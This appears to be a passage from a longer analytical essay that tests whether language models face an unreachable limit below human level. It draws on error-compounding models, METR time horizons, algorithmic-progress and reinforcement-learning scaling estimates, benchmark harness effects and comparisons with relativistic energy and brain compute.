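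The argument would be stronger if ε had a floor. If training could never push the error rate below 1 in 10,000, no model would complete tasks longer than about 6,900 steps even half the time, and the compute needed to approach that length would grow without bound. LeCun's remark that training cannot eliminate the problem could mean that such a floor exists, but his formula doesn't imply one. The formula also isn't specific to machines, and people finish long projects such as writing books and building bridges even though they make mistakes.

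### When mistakes can be put right

People finish long projects largely by finding and fixing their errors, which the formula rules out by assuming that one wrong step is fatal. Miranda's alternative is a system that moves between two states, on track and off track. If it leaves the track with probability a at each step and returns with probability r, its chance of being on track after many steps settles at

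r/(a + r)

If a is 1% and r is 20%, that chance is 95%, whether the task has a thousand steps or a million. Miranda proposes testing which formula better describes models that work with a strict checker, such as the program that verifies proofs in the language Lean, but reports no results.

Being on track at the end is enough for a proof or for a program that has to pass its tests, but not for a task where some errors can't be undone, such as sending money to the wrong account. If one error in a hundred is irreversible, the chance of success again decays exponentially with the number of steps, but at about a hundredth of the original rate. The model then has a 50% chance of completing roughly 7,000 steps, rather than 70.

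A checker helps even if it can only detect that something is wrong. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps, works in blocks of ten steps, and repeats any block the checker rejects. With a perfect checker, it would finish a 10,000-step task in about 11,000 steps on average, whereas an unchecked run would almost never succeed. If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the bad blocks, the model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 6,600 steps, 95 times as long as it could manage at the same success rate without a checker. This requires extra computation each time the model runs, but no improvement in the model itself.

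How quickly errors build up also depends on the task. Majumdar shows that the accumulated error has an upper limit when each part of the output depends mainly on nearby parts, as in code, but a lower limit when distant parts depend on one another, as in free-form writing. A verifier that checks and repairs the text at intervals reduces the error. Many token sequences can express the same right answer, and a comment on the LessWrong post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* points out that a model's text can drift from its training data without becoming false or incoherent.

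*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites evidence that prompting models to reconsider can also make correct answers wrong, and recommends counting these new errors along with the corrected ones. Coveney and Succi see some promise in systems where a language model proposes each step and other components judge it, but they doubt that AI agents will scale sustainably if they depend on language models.

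### A long task made of easy steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same length formula to argue for optimism. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task a model can complete, though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. Task length can therefore grow steadily even as gains in accuracy shrink.

The experiment tested execution alone by giving models both the knowledge and the plan. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first.

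All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error, while a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have kept that chance at about 50% for 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains did not seem to diminish. With at most four sizes per family, Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, so their experiment does not provide a value for γ.

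Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. With an error-free record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, the models made more new mistakes, and increasing model size did not prevent this.

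In this experiment, reasoning before answering kept earlier errors from making later ones more likely, while using a larger model did not. Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Removing old turns from the prompt also helped the other models, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

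Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried could not handle more than six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these results would imply per-step accuracies of 99.990% for GPT-5 and 99.948% for Claude-4 Sonnet. A test of single steps would hardly separate these two models, even though GPT-5 completed tasks five times as long.

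The task leaves out much of what makes real projects hard. It has far fewer possible actions, and because numbers can be added in any order, a model does not strictly have to work through them one by one. But the test is harsh in one respect, because the main measure of success gives no credit for correcting an earlier mistake.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures time horizons on more realistic tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and estimated how long each takes skilled people. It fitted an S-shaped curve to each AI agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. An agent's horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its curve crosses 50%. Agents can fix their own mistakes during a run, so the horizon includes the benefit of correction.

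| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last two are later METR estimates. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be too high. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the 50% point requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and a horizon that long is near the upper end of the task set.

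These figures track the horizon over calendar time, not compute. The horizon grew 91-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, while compute, training methods and the software around the models all changed. If a thousandfold increase in compute had produced the whole gain, γ would be about 0.65. If compute and better methods had each multiplied the horizon by the same factor, γ would be about 0.33. We can't tell from METR's series which estimate is closer.

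Increasing a time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, but outside that range difficulty did rise almost steadily. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

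### Whether agents have a half-life

Toby Ord proposed that METR's results follow the same exponential decay as LeCun's formula, with minutes of human working time in place of tokens. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every such minute. If T₅₀ is its 50% horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is

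S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

The horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. On this model, GPT-4's horizon implies an 18% chance of failure per minute, and Opus 4.5's implies about 0.2%.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and that its 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. METR's 2025 paper found a larger gap, with 80% horizons a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons. But the estimates are imprecise. METR first estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons at 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. By March 2026, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, METR's figures were about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The predicted ratio, 0.32, lies between these two. The 80% and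 50% horizons had doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 and 207 days respectively. METR had too little data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. They succeeded on about 50% of METR's tasks at 1.5 hours, which implies about 0.4% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the data combine people of different ability, which would slow the decline even if each person had a constant failure rate.

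In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis that uses a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant rate. But its 99% horizon would be 3 seconds instead of 52. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does. Ord concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

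A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a k below 1 even if agents do not become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 160 minutes. Overall success is 45% for tasks lasting 40 minutes and only falls to 36% for those lasting 80, because nearly all the successes come from the easier half. The failure rate therefore appears to fall with task length, although it is constant within each task.

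*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that these two explanations cannot be told apart from curves like METR's, and uses repeated runs instead. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed as often as one run of an hour-long task. For five leading models in METR's original data, two runs both succeeded more often than this predicts. This would mean that the failure rate rises within a task, or that human time is only a loose guide to difficulty. The test assumes that a longer task is like a shorter one continued for longer, which METR's data cannot confirm. On newer data, the result also depends on how METR obtained the human times.

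Zhao also cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that an agent's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Random slips would produce more mixed results, so much of the failure on long tasks probably comes from tasks the agent cannot do rather than from bad luck on steps it can do.

### Whether a horizon can become unlimited

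Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and the other writers of the forecast *AI 2027* (2025) reach the opposite conclusion from LeCun, arguing that time horizons could become unlimited at a finite level of ability. Someone who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year project, so each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last. And if a system matched people at work of every length, there would be no length at which it fell behind. In one version of the forecast, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, infinitely many doublings take

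4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 40 months

A model can have an unlimited 50% horizon and still make mistakes. In the two-state example, it makes one about every hundred steps, but its chance of being on track never falls below 95%. The horizon can also be unlimited when the model is compared with people. On the Weibull curves, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a k of 0.6 would do better than METR's human test-takers on tasks of up to about 340 hours, at which point both would succeed less than 1% of the time. If its k were 0.37, the same as theirs, people would not overtake it at any length.

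The date depends on the assumed 10%. Under that assumption, a model with a one-minute horizon and a model with a one-day horizon would both reach an unlimited horizon in 40 months if each needed four months for its next doubling. Nguyen and Fithian's results give no evidence that doublings get easier within the range they measured, since each doubling of human time above 30 minutes adds about the same amount of difficulty. Doublings might still get easier for projects lasting weeks or months, but METR's current tasks are too short to test that.

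Irreversible errors also limit how long a task a model can complete. If one step in a million causes such an error, the 50% horizon is about 690,000 steps, however well the model handles everything else. An unlimited horizon requires the rate of irreversible errors to fall to zero as the task goes on. People don't achieve that either, and to match them at every task length, a model would only need to make irreversible errors no more often than they do.

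## How new methods move the curve

The time horizons METR measured grew 91-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, partly because developers changed how they trained and ran their models. A scaling curve shows only what more compute or data achieves when the rest of the method stays the same, so it cannot by itself support premise 4, that no change of method, data or measure moves the limit.

### Three ways to improve a curve

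Suppose a method's error rate on some test, in percent, is

error = 10 + 40/C^0.2

where C is compute in arbitrary units. The error never falls to 10%, so the score never reaches 90%. A new method could lower the constant, so that every result takes a tenth of the compute. It could raise the exponent, say from 0.2 to 0.25. Or it could move the limit, say from 10% to 5%. The table gives the compute needed for three target error rates.

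| Method | Error of 20% | Error of 11% | Error of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,024 | 102 million | no finite amount |
| Lower constant | 102 | 10 million | no finite amount |
| Higher exponent | 256 | 2.6 million | no finite amount |
| Lower limit | 135 | 13,000 | 420,000 |

Lowering the constant cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten at every target error. Raising the exponent cuts it by a factor of 4 at an error of 20% and a factor of 40 at 11%, and the saving keeps growing as the target approaches the limit. Neither change makes an error of 8% achievable, because that requires lowering the limit itself. With the lower limit, reaching 8% takes less compute than the original method needed to reach 11%.

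Only a change in the limit contradicts premise 4 directly. If human level is already within the limit, the constant and the exponent determine how much compute and data are needed to reach it.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. As in item response theory, capability on this scale has no maximum, even though every score does. They then related capability to training compute F by

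capability = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of the method. The estimate of k, an average of 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because the training recipe stayed the same within each generation. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, so better methods account for roughly half of the improvement.

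The factor of 6 is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. The calculation also keeps k fixed over time, so it treats every improvement as lowering the constant. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that savings might differ between small and large models, but they had too little data to check.

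*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate comes from a line drawn through the models that had used the least training compute for their ability. It includes gains from post-training, the further training that follows text prediction. It measures the fall in compute needed to reach a level that another developer has already reached, which may be easier than setting a new record. For example, a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, and the estimate leaves out the compute used for the stronger model. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way from their estimate.

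Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply about 3- to 4-fold savings a year. Epoch AI thinks the savings are several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data rather than new algorithms.

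Savings at any of these rates add up quickly. Under the 2022 formula, cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes about 3.3 million times the compute. Better methods alone could offset that increase in about 14 years if they cut compute requirements by a factor of 3 a year, 8 years at a factor of 6, or 4 years at a factor of 60. These figures are only illustrative because the rates mostly describe benchmark performance rather than loss, and those rates may not last. If a target requires infinite compute, cutting the requirement by any fixed factor each year still leaves it infinite.

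### Whether the exponent can change

Toby Ord claims in his work on the scaling paradox that better algorithms improve only the constant in a scaling law. If so, new methods would reduce the compute needed, but it would still rise just as steeply as models improve. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested whether the compute saved depends on scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained a modern transformer, a transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, a type of network that transformers replaced.

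The two transformers had almost the same exponent, which supports Ord's claim for the years since 2017. Changes that saved the same factor at every scale also saved less in combination than expected. Multiplying the savings measured one at a time predicted that the modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but at small scale it needed only 7.9 times less.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers, however, did change the exponent. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. At that scale, switching to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, and following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on model size and data reduces it by another factor of 3.7. With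 the remaining improvements, the total reduction since 2012 is a factor of about 3,360, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000.

That is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. LSTMs might also scale better than this experiment suggests, because researchers have put much less effort into tuning large ones. Still, the experiment is evidence against treating Ord's claim as a general rule, since it describes most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested but not the most important one.

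Exponents from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the text and the tokeniser as well as the model's design. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for transformers, while Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies 0.154. Halving the reducible loss would take about 1,700 times the compute at the lower exponent and 90 times at the higher one. Only experiments that train the old and new designs on the same text can show that the new one has a better exponent.

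When savings grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the method used for comparison. For example, developers might train larger transformers each year with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but would stay at twice that of ordinary transformers. Some recorded algorithmic progress may therefore come from growing compute budgets, and would stop if those budgets stopped growing.

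The choice of target also affects how much progress is attributed to better algorithms. In its work on computer vision, Epoch AI found that algorithms seem to explain almost all progress towards a difficult target, because early models might have needed arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach it. The last column of the table above is an extreme case. At an error of 8%, the new method's saving over the original is infinite because the new method lowers the limit on error.

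### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, is no longer the only kind of training that takes a lot of compute. Many developers follow it with reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to measure how performance depends on this kind of compute. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and tested them on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. Their curve has an explicit ceiling:

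R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how sharply the curve rises. The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and its second half closely followed a curve fitted to the first half.

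Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, A. The largest reported gain came from more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, which raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Separate programs generated the model's answers and updated its parameters, and rounding made them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training rule uses the ratio between those probabilities, so small differences could distort what the model learned. A different loss function, larger batches of problems and a larger model also raised the ceiling. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the level it eventually reached.

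Other changes mainly affected speed. Generating new answers while the model was still being updated let it reach about the same ceiling with less compute. Khatri and colleagues concluded that most choices about how to average the loss, scale the rewards and select problems also mainly affected speed, although dropping problems the model had already mastered raised the ceiling in one comparison.

The distinction became less clear when they combined the best choices into one recipe. Undoing any single choice then usually changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error of 0.02. For example, going back to the older loss function lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed A. So whether a change raises the ceiling can depend on the rest of the recipe.

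Premises 1 and 2 are true of this curve, because no finite amount of compute reaches the ceiling, A. But getting close to it takes little extra compute. When B is 2, cutting the remaining gap tenfold takes about three times the compute, compared with 3.3 million times for reducible loss in pre-training. Once a run is near the ceiling, a change of recipe can improve performance much more than additional compute, which has almost no effect.

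The ceiling is also hard to estimate early in training. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau typically appears only at a late stage that most training runs never reach. Before then, a formula without a ceiling fits about as well:

R(C) = R₀ + B_lin log(C/C_ref)

Here B_lin is the gain for each unit of log compute and C_ref is a reference amount of compute. Both formulas fitted the observed results almost perfectly. Their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but were less reliable for coding and planning. The logarithmic formula can't hold indefinitely because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The sigmoid has a ceiling, but a good fit doesn't establish where that ceiling is.

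Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares reinforcement learning with letting a model reason for longer when it answers. He estimates from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that matching the gain from 100 times as much answer-time compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He argues that such increases were feasible only because developers started from a very low base, and that most future gains from this approach will have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

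Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took only 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. It could grow about 27-fold before it matched pre-training, but a 10,000-fold increase would take 375 times the pre-training compute. Ord is therefore right that developers can't repeat such increases many times.

Ord's factor of 10,000 describes one company's models and need not hold for every recipe. On Khatri and colleagues' curve, with B at 2, going from a fifth of the total gain to four fifths takes only four times the compute. They tested on problems similar to the training problems, which probably made progress faster, so their result does not refute Ord's estimate, but it does show that the returns vary widely with the test and the method.

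### Compute at answer time

A developer pays for training once but pays for answer-time compute on every question. The model can use it to reason at length before answering, or to attempt the same question many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a question that the model gets right 1% of the time, this is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

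Over a whole test, the returns to repeated attempts can be logarithmic, because questions differ so much in difficulty. Suppose the chance of success on a single attempt ranges from one in a million to certainty, with equal numbers of questions in each tenfold band. The model would find the right answer to 7% of questions with one attempt, 21% with ten, 38% with 100 and 54% with 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in attempts would let the model solve roughly one more band, or a sixth of the test.

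These figures count a question as solved if any attempt is right, but there still has to be a way to pick out the right one. A program's tests or a proof checker can do that. Without a checker, the developer can take the model's most common answer, but this fails if one mistake is more common than the right answer, as it did for the chess models trained on stronger players. A checker that accepts some wrong answers also limits accuracy, however many attempts the model makes. If 1% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong.

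Longer reasoning lets a model build on intermediate results. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though each answer also required much more compute. Longer reasoning can work without an outside checker, but it is less useful if the model cannot tell a good step from a bad one.

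The way software manages a model's earlier work can matter more than how long the model reasons. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games where the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Under the standard set-up, the model carried forward only the notes it selected. The other set-up used OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. The table gives the scores at four levels of reasoning effort.

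| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's context features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model scored higher at the lowest effort setting with OpenAI's features than at the highest setting without them. The best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On games the model solved under both set-ups, the features cut token use by 49%. Someone who had seen only the standard results could reasonably have put the model's limit at around 63%. The earlier finding that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels also comes from runs with these features.

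The same kinds of features also helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when they turned these features on, while it wrote a sixth as many tokens. Under the standard set-up, the software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

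These features do not give the model information about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol by saying that he accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair way to measure progress between models is to compare Astra's 62.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, both under the standard set-up. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% would credit the new model with gains from the software around it.

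### Prices for a fixed score and at the frontier

Cheaper methods would not help if every method required unlimited resources to approach human level. Prices have fallen quickly for levels that models have already reached. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) cites an estimate by Gundlach and co-workers that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and another estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Such estimates usually track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level.

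Zhu's own index covers the whole range of models on sale and shows a much slower decline. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a measure of capability based on benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. Average posted prices rose slightly over the same period, so the whole decline came from better models selling at similar prices. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

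Lower token prices also don't guarantee a lower price per task, because a model that reasons for longer uses more tokens. After adjusting for quality, Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen. But Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to all the earlier months, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind the estimate of 13 times a year. The result therefore doesn't test that estimate.

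Part of the improvement at the frontier comes from spending more on each test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the best scores with scores adjusted for the cost of running the test. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the best scores rose 48% faster, and progress at a limited price had levelled off. The difference was only 12% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on AIME, a mathematics competition, where scores grew at similar rates whatever the budget.

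Developers pay more to set records, and the same scores later become cheaper to reach. Both trends fit a cost that rises steeply with the score but that new methods keep reducing. Falling prices for past scores don't show that a much higher score is affordable, or even possible.

### Whether every method has its own ceiling

A sceptic can reply that further improvement isn't guaranteed. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. If progress depends on such rare discoveries, there could be long gaps between them. The gains from a new method may also level off, as they do with reinforcement learning.

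Both points are good reasons not to assume that recent rates will continue, but they are not enough to support premise 4. More precise arithmetic raised the ceiling in one set of experiments, and Kim and colleagues lowered the limit on loss for a fixed amount of text by changing how they trained their models. Even if every method has some ceiling, it does not follow that the ceiling cannot move. To show that human level is unreachable, the sceptic would also have to show that no future method has a ceiling above it. Programs that taught themselves to play board games have already passed human level at those games.

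Successive methods could still raise the ceiling by smaller and smaller amounts. If the first method can reach a score of 50 and each later one halves the remaining distance to 100, the ceilings are 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, and no method reaches 100. A series of rising ceilings cannot rule this out. But if it were happening, progress should slow even on a scale with no maximum.

Ho and colleagues' capability scale shows no such slowdown up to late 2025. Leading models improved by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year after. A forecast made in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have been slightly too low. This is weak evidence about methods, because compute was also growing and the technique used to detect the change also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

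## How the comparison with physical limits holds up

If every new method brought language models closer to human level without reaching it, human level would be like the speed of light. Physicists know exactly how much energy it takes to approach that speed, so we can compare the two cases numerically.

### Approaching the speed of light

An object of mass m moving at speed v has the kinetic energy

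K = (γ − 1)mc², with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light and γ is the Lorentz factor, which is unrelated to the scaling exponent written with the same letter. At rest, γ is 1 and the kinetic energy is zero. As v approaches c, γ grows without bound, and so does the energy.

| Speed, as a share of c | Lorentz factor | Kinetic energy, in units of mc² | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
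| 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 | |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.999 | 22.4 | 21.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.9999 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 | infinite | no finite amount | none |

In each row, the gap to the speed of light is a tenth of what it was in the row before. Near the limit, the energy is proportional to one over the square root of the gap, so shrinking the gap tenfold takes √10, or about 3.2, times the energy.

In the early 1960s, the physicist William Bertozzi tested how the speed of electrons depends on their kinetic energy by timing them over 8.4 metres. He raised their energy thirtyfold, from 0.5 to 15 million electronvolts. They should have become 5.5 times as fast according to Newton's formula. According to the relativistic formula, their speed should have risen only from 86% to 99.95% of the speed of light. His measurements agreed with the relativistic prediction.

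The compute needed rises as loss nears its limit, much as the energy needed rises as an object nears the speed of light, but it rises far faster. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes about 3.3 million times the compute. Multiplying the energy of an object already near the speed of light by the same factor would shrink the remaining gap in speed by a factor of about ten trillion. However, the limit that loss approaches is the entropy of text, not human ability.

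Even in relativity, some measures of motion have no limit. One is the distance a spaceship covers, as measured from Earth, divided by the time that passes on board. At 99% of the speed of light, the ship covers 7 light years for each year on board, and at 99.9% it covers 22.

Particle physicists also keep raising the energy of electrons after their speed has stopped changing much. Going from 15 million to 45 billion electronvolts adds only about 0.05% to an electron's speed, but collisions at the higher energy can create Z bosons, which are about 178,000 times as heavy as an electron. Similarly, a language model's ability can improve a lot when its loss falls only slightly.

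### Where the two cases differ

The speed limit follows from a theory that physicists have tested in many independent ways, and nobody adjusts the formula for kinetic energy to fit new data. At the SLAC laboratory in California, physicists compared the speeds of gamma rays and electrons with energies of up to 20.5 billion electronvolts over about a kilometre and detected no difference. By the formula, the electrons should have finished only about a third of a micrometre behind the gamma rays.

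The loss curve has a lower limit as secure as a physical one, since no predictor can have an average loss below the entropy of the text. But researchers estimate the limit's value, and the compute and data needed to approach it, by fitting five constants to training runs. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the constants to the same runs, the estimated limit rose from 1.69 to 1.82 nats.

The kinetic energy formula also gives the minimum energy that any engine must supply. A rocket and a particle accelerator both need at least (γ − 1)mc², and better engineering can only reduce the energy they waste. A scaling law gives the compute and data that one method needs, and another method may need less, as transformers did compared with LSTMs. No engine can raise the speed of light, but new methods can change the limit for language models, as Kim and colleagues' did for a fixed amount of text.

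The most important difference is that human-level performance already exists. Billions of brains reach it after a finite amount of experience, including far less text than language models train on, whereas no object with mass has ever travelled at the speed of light.

### What the brain proves

A brain runs on about 20 watts, so in 30 years it uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), at New Carlisle in Indiana, has a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. At full capacity, its computing hardware would use 5,300 kilowatt-hours in about 18 seconds.

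How much computation the brain does is much less certain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, gave most weight to an estimate based on signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries about 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, modelling them takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought this range would probably cover learning too, and compared the estimate with several others.

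| Basis of the estimate | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Image recognition, scaled up from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Minimum energy for erasing information, at 20 watts | up to 7 × 10²¹ |

The last figure is the most computation that an ideal computer doing standard arithmetic could perform on the brain's energy. Matching the brain could take more, because the brain's operations need not resemble standard arithmetic. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. The minimum needed for these tasks could be lower than any of these estimates, since the brain is only one example of a system that can do them.

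Current hardware covers most of this range. One Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, it needs up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment. That is 85 times as much as a brain uses. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the data centre Colossus 2 would soon have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP per second. Besides calculating fast, a computer needs enough memory and has to move data in and out of it quickly.

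The brain shows that a physical system can reach human level with finite resources, but not that a language model can. The introduction to Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, assumes that sufficiently powerful computers could in principle do the brain's tasks, which a critic could dispute. Even if the assumption is right, the software might have to work very differently from a language model.

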